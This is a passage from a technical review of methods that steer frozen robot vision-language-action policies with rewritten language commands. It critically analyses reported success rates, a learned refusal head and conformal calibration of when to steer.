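The analogy with expert iteration is inexact in one respect. In Hex, each new apprentice improves the next search, but Jeong and colleagues describe their search as local, limited to paraphrases of a fixed sequence. It can find that "block" works better than "cube", but not that the robot should pick up the red cube first or move an obstacle out of the way.

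The search seems to matter more than the amount of narration. Versions of the system trained on 10, 30 and 50 narrated videos per task had success rates of 60.8%, 59.7% and 63.9% in the training scenes, compared with 51.2% for the unmodified policy.

### Success rates in simulation

The frozen policy in simulation was a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. Jeong and colleagues trained the language feedback policy on ten LIBERO tasks with a changed background and camera position, then tested it in those scenes, in the original LIBERO scenes, and in both kinds of scene with extra objects on the table. Each percentage in the table comes from 2,500 rollouts, 50 for each of five wordings of each task. The fine-tuned policy is the version of π0.5 whose own weights the team retrained on its successful rollouts.

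| Simulated scenes | Unmodified policy | Fine-tuned policy | Narration only | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed view (training scenes) | 51.2% | 60.6% | 55.0% | 63.9% |
| Changed view, extra objects | 46.7% | 50.7% | 47.3% | 55.0% |
| Original view | 92.4% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Original view, extra objects | 89.8% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 88.5% |
| Average | 70.0% | 70.5% | 68.2% | 75.0% |

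The 24.7% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative and applies only to the training scenes, where it equals about 13 percentage points. The average gain across all four kinds of scene was 5 points.

Narration alone did worse on average than no steering. It lost 3 points in the original scenes and nearly 9 with extra objects added, close to the losses from fine-tuning the policy. Jeong and colleagues argue that steering with language generalises better than changing the policy, but these results show that a model trained only to narrate has the same weakness as a fine-tuned policy. An untrained Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 70.2%, about the same as no steering.

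The results after the search also depend on refusal. In 43.4% of rollouts, the system predicted that steering would not help and gave the policy the original instruction. With refusal switched off, the average success rate was 70.9%, less than one percentage point above the unmodified policy's. The commands therefore helped in some scenes and did harm in others, so the system had to predict when to use them.

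The comparison is less fair because the fine-tuned policy had no equivalent of refusal. A user could keep both sets of weights and load the original ones when the camera is in its usual position. Based on the table, this would give an average of 73.4%, only 1.6 points below the language feedback policy. That estimate is optimistic, since a real system would sometimes choose the wrong weights, but it suggests that much of the language feedback policy's advantage over fine-tuning comes from being able to return to the original behaviour.

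### Success rates on the physical arm

The gains on the physical arm were much larger. The four tasks were sorting the cubes, putting a cube in a mug and the mug in a basket, putting a marker and a block on a plate, and putting a bowl on a microwave and closing its door. The table shows averages over the four tasks, with 30 rollouts per task and condition.

| Condition | Unmodified policy | Narration only | After search |
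|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scene and instruction | 50.0% | 72.5% | 85.8% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 31.7% | 40.0% | 65.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 30.0% | 36.7% | 60.0% |

The complete system, which adds a calibrated refusal rule, reached 82.5% in the ordinary condition.

These results are better evidence that the commands themselves help, because the system refused in only 9.7% of the rollouts on the arm. In the ordinary condition, narration alone, which gives the frozen policy a long request one step at a time, accounts for 22.5 of the 35.8 points gained. With extra objects or a reworded instruction, most of the gain came from the search.

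The microwave task was an exception. Narration alone lowered its success rate in all three conditions, for example from 46.7% to 16.7% when there were extra objects. The search recovered most of the loss, but when the instruction was reworded, the success rate was still 46.7%, compared with 66.7% for the unmodified policy.

The team did not report results for a fine-tuned policy on the arm, so all the evidence that steering beats fine-tuning comes from simulation.

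### New combinations of objects

The trained model can also instruct the robot on tasks for which nobody has run a search. In tests of two such tasks on the arm, success rose from 30.0% to 80.0% at putting a marker in a bowl and the bowl on a plate, and from 33.3% to 73.3% at putting a bag of chips and a cup in a basket. Narration alone reached 46.7% on each task.

In simulation, the team tested 13 new combinations of LIBERO objects and actions. The unmodified policy, the fine-tuned policy and the language feedback policy all scored zero on seven of them. The table shows the other six, in which the robot had to put two objects in a basket.

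| Objects | Unmodified policy | Fine-tuned policy | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese and tomato sauce | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| Milk and tomato sauce | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Orange juice and tomato sauce | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Alphabet soup and butter | 36% | 10% | 88% |
| Orange juice and butter | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Tomato sauce and butter | 40% | 46% | 30% |

The average for these six tasks rose from 28.3% to 38.3%, but nearly all of the increase came from the soup and butter task. Without it, the average gain was under 2 percentage points. Across all 13 tasks, the average rose from 13.1% to 17.7%. The claim that the system can solve new combinations therefore holds for some tasks, mostly those where the frozen policy already succeeded fairly often.

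The seven unsolved tasks included putting a wine bottle in a drawer, putting a red mug on a plate, and a task with cream cheese and tomato sauce. The unmodified policy handled the same two objects 88% of the time in a different scene, so it could evidently recognise and move them there but not in the unsolved task's scene. This fits the finding in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that policies often use words to recall a location from training.

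### Does steering need less data than fine-tuning?

Jeong and colleagues also report that their method needs a fifth as much data as fine-tuning the robot policy. They trained both on 10, 30 or 50 successful rollouts per task, and the language feedback policy trained on 10 matched or outperformed the robot policy fine-tuned on 50.

This comparison counts only the successful rollouts used in the last stage of training and leaves out the search. The unmodified policy succeeds about half the time in the training scenes, so collecting 50 successes for fine-tuning takes about 100 rollouts per task, while the search alone takes 1,000. The language method therefore used about ten times as many rollouts as fine-tuning. Reducing the final training set to 10 successes doesn't lower the total much, because the search still has to find the commands that produced them.

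More rollouts might not have helped the fine-tuned policy, which had stopped improving by 50 successes per task. The language method can also be used without access to the weights.

A user who has the weights could also fine-tune the policy on successes it achieved with better commands instead of the original instruction. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoachSI* on 18 long tasks in simulated kitchens. Their policy was a world action model, which predicts both the robot's motions and video of what will happen next. They used a vision-language model, without further training, as a coach. Before each action chunk, the coach looked at the scene and chose the next step from a short list written for the task.

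The team kept the successful rollouts and replaced the coach's commands in them with the original instruction. They then trained the policy on these rollouts, mixed with four times as many human demonstrations from its earlier training. The table shows the success rates in new kitchens.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% |
| Before training, with the coach giving commands | 41.9% |
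| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes without the coach | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach sees images | 56.8% |
| Trained on coached successes, coach reads a description of the scene | 59.3% |

The last four rows are success rates without a coach. When the recordings kept the coach's commands, the trained policy succeeded only 51.7% of the time, so replacing those commands with the original instruction was essential. The method taught the policy to carry out the whole task from one request.

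For someone with access to the weights, this is a strong alternative to a language feedback policy because it needs no second model at deployment and so adds no delay. The results don't show whether the training damaged other skills, though the human demonstrations in the mixture should help prevent that. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same policy and tasks.

### Does it help to update the command?

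The coach lowered the success rate by 5.5 percentage points when it gave commands directly, even though it often helped. With the coach, the policy completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed on its own, which added about 15 points. Failures in episodes it had completed without the coach must therefore have subtracted about 20 points. Some of those failures were probably chance, because the policy doesn't always succeed twice from the same starting point.

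The right command can help a robot that has stopped making progress. Tao and colleagues collected 500 such situations from two policies. With the original instruction, the robot made no further progress in 97% of attempts. Naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. Paraphrasing the original instruction made little difference, and naming the wrong step made the robot less likely to complete the task.

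Constant instruction can also lower a policy's success rate. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an untrained vision-language model watch a simulated WidowX arm and add advice to the original instruction. When it added a description of the next step at every check, the success rates of five VLAs fell by 12 to 17 points. When it added advice only after detecting a failure, the changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2. The policies had learned from recordings with one instruction per task, so the added text was unlike anything in their training data. In the method of Jeong and colleagues, by contrast, each command replaces the instruction, and the search has already tested its wording on the policy.

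Even with these advantages, the evidence for updating the command is modest. Jeong and colleagues compared three kinds of search in simulation, all with refusal:

| Search | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One rewritten instruction for the whole rollout (open-loop) | 71.3% |
| Updated commands, each step reworded separately (closed-loop) | 70.4% |
| Updated commands, whole sequence reworded together (closed-loop) | 75.0% |

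One of the two closed-loop systems beat the open-loop system by 3.7 points, but the other did slightly worse than the open-loop system. Updating the command was therefore not enough to improve on a single good instruction, and how the search explored possible wordings also mattered.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that rewording the whole sequence at once makes the search easier. A rollout shows only whether the complete sequence worked, so if each step is reworded separately, a failure doesn't show which wording was responsible. Testing 16 complete sequences many times avoids this problem but leaves most combinations untried.

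The standard errors of these success rates are only 0.4 to 0.5 points, but they measure variation between rollouts, not between training runs. The versions trained on 30 and 50 narrated videos differed by 4.2 points in the training scenes. If the number of videos has little effect, as the team concludes, variation between training runs alone can produce a difference of that size. The 3.7-point advantage may well be real, because averages over four kinds of scene should vary less than the result in one. Training each system several times would show whether it is.

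#### Recovering from a disturbance

A closed-loop system should have the clearest advantage when something unexpected happens. Jeong and colleagues show an example in which a person took the green cube out of the blue basket after the robot had put it there. The unmodified policy picked the cube up but put it in the orange basket. The language feedback policy issued the command "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the robot corrected the mistake.

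This is an illustration, not a measured success rate. It also compares the system with the original instruction, so it doesn't show whether a good open-loop rewrite would have recovered too.

Other evidence suggests that a new command doesn't always work in the middle of a task. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot the wrong instruction and corrected it after three action chunks. The robot completed the corrected task in only 7% of episodes. The researchers explain that a policy learns to follow an instruction from the usual starting positions, not from halfway through a different task, perhaps with the wrong object in its gripper. When the robot first reversed its movements with the gripper open and then followed the new instruction, it completed 91% to 100% of the tasks in which the request had been misheard or changed.

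The cube example is probably an easier case. The cube was back on the table and the task had not changed, so the situation resembled the start of a step the policy already knew.

### The cost in speed

The frozen π0.5 takes 68 milliseconds to produce an action chunk, so it can update its plan 14.7 times a second. With the language feedback policy, each update takes 274 milliseconds, and the rate falls to 3.6 a second. Writing the command takes 204 of those milliseconds.

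Jeong and colleagues consider this fast enough for their experiments. In simulation, the arm needs a new chunk every 250 milliseconds. The system is slightly too slow for that, but the delay makes no difference in a simulator that waits for the next command. A physical arm on the same schedule would have to pause briefly or carry out more movements from each chunk. In the team's physical tests, the arm carried out eight movements per chunk, which allowed more time.

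Most calls to the language feedback policy produce the same command again. On the physical arm, a successful rollout of the cube task took 627 movements on average, which means about 78 calls for a task with about four steps. The team suggests reusing earlier outputs or updating the command in the background while the arm moves. With background updates, the arm would sometimes briefly follow an old command after the scene had changed.

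Larger models take much longer. RoboThink uses Claude Opus 5.5 to watch the robot, and the robot stands still during each call, which takes about eight seconds. The system therefore calls the model only after the first three action chunks and then after every fourth one. Successful episodes took a median of 55 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the policy alone, which succeeded much less often. A small model trained to give the commands can check the scene before every chunk.

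Good commands can also reduce the number of movements a task takes. On five of the six physical tasks, successful rollouts with the language feedback policy took 12% to 35% fewer movements than successful rollouts of the unmodified policy. On the sixth, which involved the marker and the bowl, they took 4% more. These figures exclude failed attempts and count movements, not seconds, so they don't show whether the steered robot finishes sooner.

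## When should the original instruction be left alone?

Changing an instruction can do far more damage than a poor instruction does. In *Think Only When Needed*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) took the usual instruction for a frozen OpenVLA-OFT and added text from stored demonstrations of similar tasks, a common way to guide a policy without retraining it. The average success rate fell from 92.47% to 3.00% over 1,200 simulated rollouts, repeated three times.

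The team then ran six kinds of command from the same 500 starting states to test whether the content of the extra text was to blame.

| Command | Successes in 500 rollouts |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 499 |
| Original instruction plus relevant text | 0 |
| Original instruction plus meaningless text of the same length | 0 |
| Short fixed form, correct | 497 |
| Short fixed form, wrong object | 497 |
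| Short fixed form, wrong target | 496 |

The relevant text and the meaningless text failed equally. Zhou and colleagues call this prompt-form collapse. They think it happens because OpenVLA-OFT was fine-tuned on short instructions in one stable format, and added text changes the input's length, the position of each token and where the instruction ends. The results fit this explanation, but the team did not test it inside the network.

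The last two rows are a reason for caution about the other successes. The arm completed the user's task even when the command named a different object, whereas a policy that followed its instructions would have gone to that object. This policy was therefore barely using the meaning of the words, as Fei and colleagues had found for OpenVLA-OFT.

The collapse is probably unusually severe in this policy. Added subgoals slightly helped the original OpenVLA in Wei's tests, and constant advice lowered performance by at most 17 points in tests by Park, Kim and colleagues. Appending text is therefore risky in general, but it does not typically reduce performance to almost zero.

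### Admitting a new command in only one form

Zhou and colleagues' system, TOWN-VLA, proposes a command in one step and decides whether to use it in another. It retrieves the five of its 48 stored demonstrations whose task descriptions are closest to the request. It ranks these mainly by how many words they share with the request's object and target, then checks at most the top two. A candidate fails the check if its object or its target has no word in common with the request.

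If a candidate passes, the system writes a command that always has the form "put", object, relation, target, such as "put the black bowl on the plate". It never sends the policy the stored plans or hints. If neither candidate passes, it sends the original instruction character for character, because even a capital letter can change what a policy does, as Watts and Cui found with "Pepsi".

In an audit of 900 rollouts, the system restored the original instruction exactly in 525 and issued a new command in 375, all of which kept the object, relation and target of the request. In a separate audit with 1,200 starting states, however, 60 of the 1,000 new commands the system admitted changed at least one of those three parts. The check is loose enough that a stored task about a white bowl can pass when the request is for a black one.

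TOWN-VLA's memory seems to contribute little. In the 500-state test, commands built from the request alone were identical to those built with the retrieved demonstrations. TOWN-VLA's effect there came from restating the request in a short form, much like the plain restatements that helped in Watts and Cui's experiments.

On LIBERO-Plus, the system raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 69.5% to 73.1%, or 362 extra successes in 10,030 rollouts. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.9 to 5.5 points. The gain was 6.5 points on reworded instructions, 6.0 points when the arm started in an unusual pose, and 5.1 points with new camera positions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system helps most when the instruction is degraded, but that doesn't explain the gains when only the pose or camera changed. They say they still have to trace the source of the improvement.

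Another test used a physical PiPER arm controlled by a frozen π0.5. The instruction was always "Grasp the white object and place it upright in the green tray". With the two methods interleaved at random, successes rose from 79 to 118 out of 150 (52.7% to 78.7%), and the gain was at least 22 percentage points in each of three scenes. Chance can't explain a difference this large. But because the instruction never varied, the experiment compares two ways of requesting one task, and two phrasings of the same task often differ by that much.

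#### Gates that did not beat doing nothing

The word-overlap check can't predict whether a new command will help, so Zhou and colleagues tried several gates, which are rules for deciding when to use the new command. Label-free gates decide without the benchmark's task labels, as they would in a real deployment. The team fixed the test in advance, with 24 groups of rollouts for development and 36 for evaluation.

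The unmodified policy, which kept the original instruction, succeeded in 91.81% of the evaluation rollouts, and no gate for deciding when to allow new commands did better. A learned gate allowed them in only two of the 36 groups and scored the same as the unmodified policy. A gate based on text similarity allowed none. Gates that intervened in 32 groups scored between 90.1% and 91.0%, and a system that always intervened scored 90.3%.

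A gate that did use the labels also failed to raise the success rate. Across 3,000 rollouts, it saved computation by skipping half of the retrievals and kept the same 2,826 successes.

The short commands also failed because they dropped details about drawers, cabinets or relative positions. On a set of requests that mentioned these, the original instructions succeeded in 20 of 30 rollouts and the short commands in none.

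### Predicting whether steering will help

Jeong and colleagues predict the benefit of steering directly. Their search over command sequences, which also supplies the training data for the language feedback policy, produces a measured language improvement for each task. They use these measurements to train an improvement head, a small network that takes the first camera images and the original instruction and predicts how much steering will change the success rate. The head reads the final internal activations of the frozen language feedback policy and has a single hidden layer of 64 units. Training minimises

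E[ ( ψ(o₀, ℓ) − Δ̂ )² ]

where ψ is the head's prediction, o₀ the first images, ℓ the original instruction and Δ̂ the measured improvement.

The simplest rule is to steer when ψ is zero or more and otherwise give the policy the original instruction. The head uses only the first images, so the system makes this choice once per rollout and can't start steering later if the robot begins to fail.

Jeong and colleagues argue that it is easier to predict whether steering can help than to find commands that help, so in new scenes they leave both models unchanged and adjust only the threshold. Some adjustment is necessary because, with the threshold at zero, the system steered in 38.9% of the simulated cases where steering was harmful and in 61.1% of such cases on the physical arm.

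### Setting the threshold

The adjustment uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn any model's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that the guarantee holds however bad the model is. The guarantee requires calibration cases with known outcomes, drawn from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle later.

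Jeong and colleagues collect calibration cases in scenes and wordings that neither the language feedback policy nor the improvement head trained on, with 20 for each combination of changes. They measure whether steering helped and keep only the cases in which it did harm. Let m be the number of harmful cases, and let s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₘ₎ be the head's predictions for them, sorted from lowest to highest. For a target error rate α, the threshold is

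q̂ = s₍ₖ₎, with k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than m, the threshold is infinite and the system never steers. Otherwise it steers when ψ ≥ q̂.

The proof depends only on ranks. Suppose a new case arrives in which steering would be harmful. If it comes from the same distribution as the m calibration cases, nothing distinguishes it from them, so its score is equally likely to fall in any of the m + 1 positions among theirs. Leaving ties aside, the system wrongly steers only if the new score lands in one of the positions above s₍ₖ₎. There are m + 1 − k of these, so

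P(steer | steering is harmful) = (m + 1 − k) / (m + 1) ≤ α

The proof makes no assumption about how accurate the head is.

With 19 harmful cases and α at 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. A new harmful case's score has 20 possible positions among these 19, and two are above the threshold (between the 18th and 19th scores, and above the 19th). The chance of wrongly steering is 2/20, or 10%.

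With eight harmful cases and a 10% limit, the system never steers. The threshold would have to be the ninth score (9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9), and there are only eight. Even a threshold at the highest of the eight scores would let through one new harmful case in nine, or 11.1%, which is over the limit. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the minimum as 1/α − 1 cases, where α is the limit, so a 10% limit needs nine cases and a 5% limit needs 19.

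#### What a small calibration set costs

The 10% limit is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have collected. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the true error rate with any one set varies around that average, and varies more when the set is small. With 19 harmful cases, their formula implies about an 8% chance that the true rate is above 20%. They suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which would usually keep the true rate between 8% and 12%.

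A bad score leaves the guarantee valid but makes the system useless. If the improvement head produced random numbers, the system would steer in about 10% of harmful cases and about 10% of helpful ones.

#### An earlier use in robotics

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had already applied conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in language. In its system, KnowNo, a language model lists several possible next steps and assigns each one a probability. Calibration sets a threshold, and the robot keeps every step above it. The robot carries out the step if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several, as when someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls.

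Ren and colleagues set a target of 75% for a toy-food sorting task. The physical robot completed 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It needed help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials. The researchers used 400 calibration cases and a stricter form of the guarantee, which holds with 99% probability for the particular calibration set they collected.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step the person chooses, but frozen VLAs often can't. Jeong and colleagues account for this by calibrating on what the policy does when given the commands. Their fallback, passing on the original instruction, also takes none of the user's time. But it can't resolve an ambiguous request, and the robot may still fail.

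*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a system that predicts the outcomes of a policy's possible motions and describes them in words. The paper warns that when the scores are badly calibrated, too many options pass the threshold and the robot asks for help too often.

### What refusal adds

The table shows the decisions Jeong and colleagues report with a threshold of zero and with the calibrated threshold at α = 10%. A harmless case is one where steering helps or makes no difference.

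| Setting | Steered when harmful | Steered when harmless | Refused overall | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, threshold at zero | 38.9% | 70.2% | 43.4% | 66.2% |
| Simulation, calibrated | 9.3% | 67.8% | 57.7% | 77.7% |
| Physical arm, threshold at zero | 61.1% | 100.0% | 9.7% | 84.7% |
| Physical arm, calibrated | 2.2% | 99.6% | 24.7% | 99.2% |

In simulation, calibration removed about three quarters of the harmful steering but also reduced useful steering by 2.4 points. The measured error was 9.3%, close to the 10% limit, and it tracked the limit as that varied from 5% to 40%. The system still did not steer in almost a third of the simulated cases where steering would have done no harm.

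The near-perfect result on the arm rests on less evidence than it seems to. The published rates imply that steering was harmful in 90 of the 360 rollouts, and that calibration cut how many of those were wrongly steered from 55 to 2. The microwave task also has exactly 90 rollouts. If all the harmful cases came from that task, the head only had to recognise one scene.

That task is also where calibration made a visible difference, raising the success rate with the reworded instruction from 46.7% to 70.0%. This is only one success in 30 above the unmodified policy, so calibration removed the loss caused by steering but did not clearly produce a gain.

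Across all four training tasks and three conditions, calibration raised average success from 70.6% to 72.8%. Of those 2.2 points, 1.9 came from the reworded microwave task. In the ordinary version of the cube-and-mug task, calibration lowered success from 83.3% to 76.7%, a difference of two rollouts out of 30.

The simulation results, averaged over 10,000 rollouts, show how much each part of the system contributed:

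| System | Success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 70.0% | |
| Always steering | 70.9% | +0.9 |
| Refusing when the predicted improvement is negative | 75.0% | +4.0 |
| Refusing below the calibrated threshold | 76.0% | +1.0 |

Most of the pooled gain came from refusing, which removed many of the losses that had nearly cancelled the gains from steering. Refusing could not have raised the success rate without good commands to choose from, because a system that always refuses succeeds 70.0% of the time.

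Calibration added the last percentage point of improvement. That gain is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance, but the breakdown by scene suggests it is real. Calibration raised success from 92.5% to 95.0% in the original LIBERO scenes and from 88.5% to 90.9% in the same scenes with extra objects. The unmodified policy was already strong in both, so steering had more successes to turn into failures. Calibration lowered success by 0.1 and 0.8 points in the two kinds of scene with a changed view. The calibrated system did at least as well as the unmodified policy in all four kinds of scene.

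### Harm among the steered cases

The guarantee is easy to misread. It limits how often the system steers when steering is harmful. A user who sees the robot being steered wants to know something else, which is how likely it is that steering is harmful now. The answer depends on how common harmful cases are. If h is the share of cases in which steering is harmful, F the rate of steering in those cases and T the rate of steering in the others, then

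P(harmful | steered) = h·F / ( h·F + (1 − h)·T )

The published rates for the simulation imply that h is about 43.5%. With F at 9.3% and T at 67.8%, about 9.6% of the steered cases are harmful. With the threshold at zero, the same calculation gives about 30%, so calibration cut the harmful share by about two thirds.

The 9.6% is close to the 10% limit only by coincidence. If the robot moved to a kitchen where the policy responds badly to new commands, 90% of cases might be harmful. With F and T unchanged, about 55% of the steered cases would then be harmful, even though the guarantee would still hold.

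Other methods limit the share of bad cases among those the system acts on. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, shortlist candidates, such as job applicants or possible drugs, while limiting the proportion of wrong picks. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes a similar limit for a classifier that may decline to answer. Either could be a starting point for steering, although Jin and Candès choose from a whole pool at once, and a robot usually must decide on one task at a time.

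*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tries this with motions instead of commands. The system generates several variants of a VLA's action chunk, picks the best one and then decides whether to execute it or do nothing. The goal was for fewer than 5% of executed motions to press too hard. The system met this goal in 86% of random splits of the data, while executing a motion in 78% of its decisions. However, the threshold formula limits bad motions to 5% of all decisions, including those where the system does nothing, so up to 6.4% of the executed motions can be bad when it executes 78%.

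Singh and colleagues also found that two signs of uncertainty that take little compute, the policy's own confidence and the disagreement between the variants, had almost no correlation with forceful contact in their main set-up. Both mostly reflected how much random noise the researchers had added to create the variants. A network trained on past violations did much better, which supports training an improvement head on measured outcomes.

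No method can avoid refusing often when harmful cases are common. If a system refuses a share r of all cases and keeps harm below α among the rest, then h can be at most r + α(1 − r), even if every refused case was harmful. Rearranging gives the minimum that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) derives for language models:

r ≥ (h − α) / (1 − α)

When h is 43.5% and α is 10%, a system must refuse at least 37% of cases. The calibrated system refused 57.7% in simulation. When h is 90%, the minimum is 89%.

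The guarantee also does not limit the size of the harm. A case in which steering lowers performance by one percentage point counts the same as one in which it lowers performance by fifty, so the few harmful cases that pass could be the worst ones.

The 10% limit doesn't protect each task separately, either. The system could steer wrongly every time on one task and never on the others, and still meet the limit. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that conformal guarantees hold on average over a population, and that exact guarantees for each individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data. Singh and colleagues reduced this problem by setting a separate threshold for each task. In the task with the weakest protection, the 5% limit then held in 93% of splits, up from 71%. But this requires at least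 19 calibration cases for every task.

### Ties and noisy labels

The rank argument assumes that no two scores are equal, but the steering rule includes scores equal to the threshold. If all 19 harmful calibration cases scored 0.2, the threshold would be 0.2, and a new harmful case with the same score would be steered every time, not 10% of the time. Ties can happen because the head always gives the same prediction for the same picture and sentence, and a simulator may start several rollouts from an identical scene. Steering only when the score is strictly above the threshold q̂ would keep the error within the limit despite ties. Angelopoulos and Bates use the same strict comparison in a rule for detecting unusual cases. Adding a tiny random number to each score also works.

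Errors in the labels are harder to fix, because the true language improvement of a calibration case can only be estimated from a limited number of rollouts. If steering truly raises success from 50% to 55% and each rate is measured with 20 rollouts, steering will appear harmful about a third of the time.

Mislabelling helpful cases as harmful usually makes the system too cautious. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study a closely related problem, in which a calibration set meant to contain only normal cases also contains a few outliers. These outliers tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the method miss more outliers. The mislabelled helpful cases should affect steering in the same way, provided that the head gives them higher scores.

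The opposite mistake, treating a harmful case as helpful, can break the guarantee. If the three highest-scoring of the 19 harmful cases looked helpful by luck, the calibration would leave them out. With 16 cases left, k is 17 × 0.9 = 15.3, rounded up to 16, so the threshold drops to the 16th of the original 19 scores. A new harmful case then has a 4 in 20 chance of scoring above the threshold, which doubles the error rate to 20%. Bashari and colleagues saw the same effect when they cleaned a calibration set by deleting its highest scores, which also removed genuine cases.

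Which effect dominates depends on the data. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (2022), Einbinder, Bates and colleagues calibrated an image classifier with labels that were wrong about 5% of the time. The method became more cautious, and its sets of possible answers contained the right one about 93% of the time, against a target of 90%. But the rate fell below the target in a simulated test where the errors mostly relabelled cases from the rarest class as the most common one. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that when the guarantee is for each class separately, as in Jeong and colleagues' method, the rate can be above or below the target.

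Harmful cases were the minority on the physical arm, so the main concern is labelling a harmful case as helpful. The measured error rates can't rule out such mislabelling because they also rely on estimated labels. More rollouts for the cases near zero improvement would help most, since those are the easiest to mislabel.

### New kinds of scene

The calibration cases have to resemble the cases in which the robot will work, a limit that Jeong and colleagues state. Their strongest evidence that the error follows the target comes from dividing rollouts at random into calibration and test sets, so both sets contain the same tasks and the same kinds of change. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but it doesn't show what happens when the robot meets a change missing from the calibration set, such as a new room or a different gripper.

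The number of calibration cases can also be misleading. The team judges whether steering is harmful for each combination of task and condition as a whole, so one difficult combination can supply 20 harmful cases. Those cases show how the head's scores vary between rollouts of that combination, but they provide little evidence about a task that is difficult for another reason.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a correction for cases where the mix of inputs shifts but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A new scene may also change that relationship, for example if a command that helped in the old kitchen now sends the arm to the wrong shelf.

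The alternative is to recalibrate in the new place. At the 10% level, this requires at least nine harmful cases, so if a quarter of cases are harmful, as on the physical arm, the user has to test about 36. Running each case 20 times with steering and 20 times without, at a minute per rollout, would take about 24 hours of robot time. Until recalibration is done, the user can keep passing on the original instruction, which leaves the policy no worse than without steering.

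## What can words not fix, and what can be done then?

Passing on the original instruction unchanged keeps steering from doing harm, but it won't help a robot that was already failing. Better wording will not help if the policy has never learned the motion or misjudges where an object is. Words also do little when the request is about how to perform a movement, or when the robot is already halfway through the wrong task. Most of these failures have remedies, but nearly all of the remedies need more access to the policy than its text input.

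### Missing skills and misplaced objects

Some policies, such as π0, can produce a different motion each time from the same input, and drawing several motions helps to tell a missing skill from a poor command. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) tested a frozen π0 on a physical arm with four objects unlike those in its training data, including a roll of tape and a whiteboard eraser. The arm put them in the right place in 24% of 80 rollouts. The success rate rose to 43% when a second system drew five candidate motions at a time and picked the one with the best predicted outcome. The policy's candidates often included a usable motion, so a missing skill did not explain all the failures. If every candidate is bad under many different commands, the skill probably is missing.

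Some policies lack memory. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) asked a frozen π0-FAST to swap two sponges using a spare plate. The policy keeps no record of earlier images, so it cannot tell which sponge it has already moved, and it never completed the swap. A series of commands from a model that kept a record of the earlier steps might have solved this, but Chan and Kao did not test that.

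Rewording may help with some perception errors more than others. VLA Grounder showed that a simpler description can help a policy find a symbol it doesn't recognise. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that several VLAs use an object's name to recall where it stood during training, and a clearer name may help less in that case. Chan and Kao tested four requests for coloured blocks, and for two of them π0-FAST took the wrong block every time. A few nudges in the right direction raised success on both to 100%. Chan and Kao did not try other wordings, so "the small green block" might have worked too.

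### Instructions about how to move

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park and colleagues distinguish What-level instructions, which say what to do ("put the carrot on the plate"), from How-level instructions, which say how to do it ("grasp the carrot by its green end"). They point out that research on language in VLAs has mostly studied the What level. Accurate advice about how to do a task should raise the success rate, or at least not lower it.

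They tested this on simulated WidowX tasks with π0, two other general VLAs, and two VLAs meant to follow instructions more closely. For each of the 684 failed rollouts they collected, a Gemini model received the video and simulator measurements, such as the distance between gripper and object, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 corrections by hand, and 44 matched the actual failure.

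They then reran each failure from the same starting position in three ways. The first, a retry, kept the original instruction and changed only the random numbers. The second added the correction to the instruction. The third added a reversed correction, which might say "left" where the true one said "right". The retry recovered 143 of the 684 failures, the true correction 70 and the reversed correction 56. The difference between true and reversed corrections was not statistically significant for any of the five models.

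The comparison with the retry is somewhat unfair to the corrections, because the corrected reruns started from the same random numbers that had just led to a failure. The reversed corrections are a better comparison because their reruns started from those numbers too. Park and colleagues also checked the arm's movements. If a policy acts on the advice, its arm should travel further in the named direction under the true correction than under the reversed one. This happened in about 53% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from a policy that ignored the advice.

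Advice during the task did no better. Adding the next step at every check lowered success by 12 to 17 points, as described earlier. The two VLAs designed to follow instructions more closely lost the most, an average of 17 points compared with 13 for the others, so a policy that is better at identifying the task is not necessarily better at following advice.

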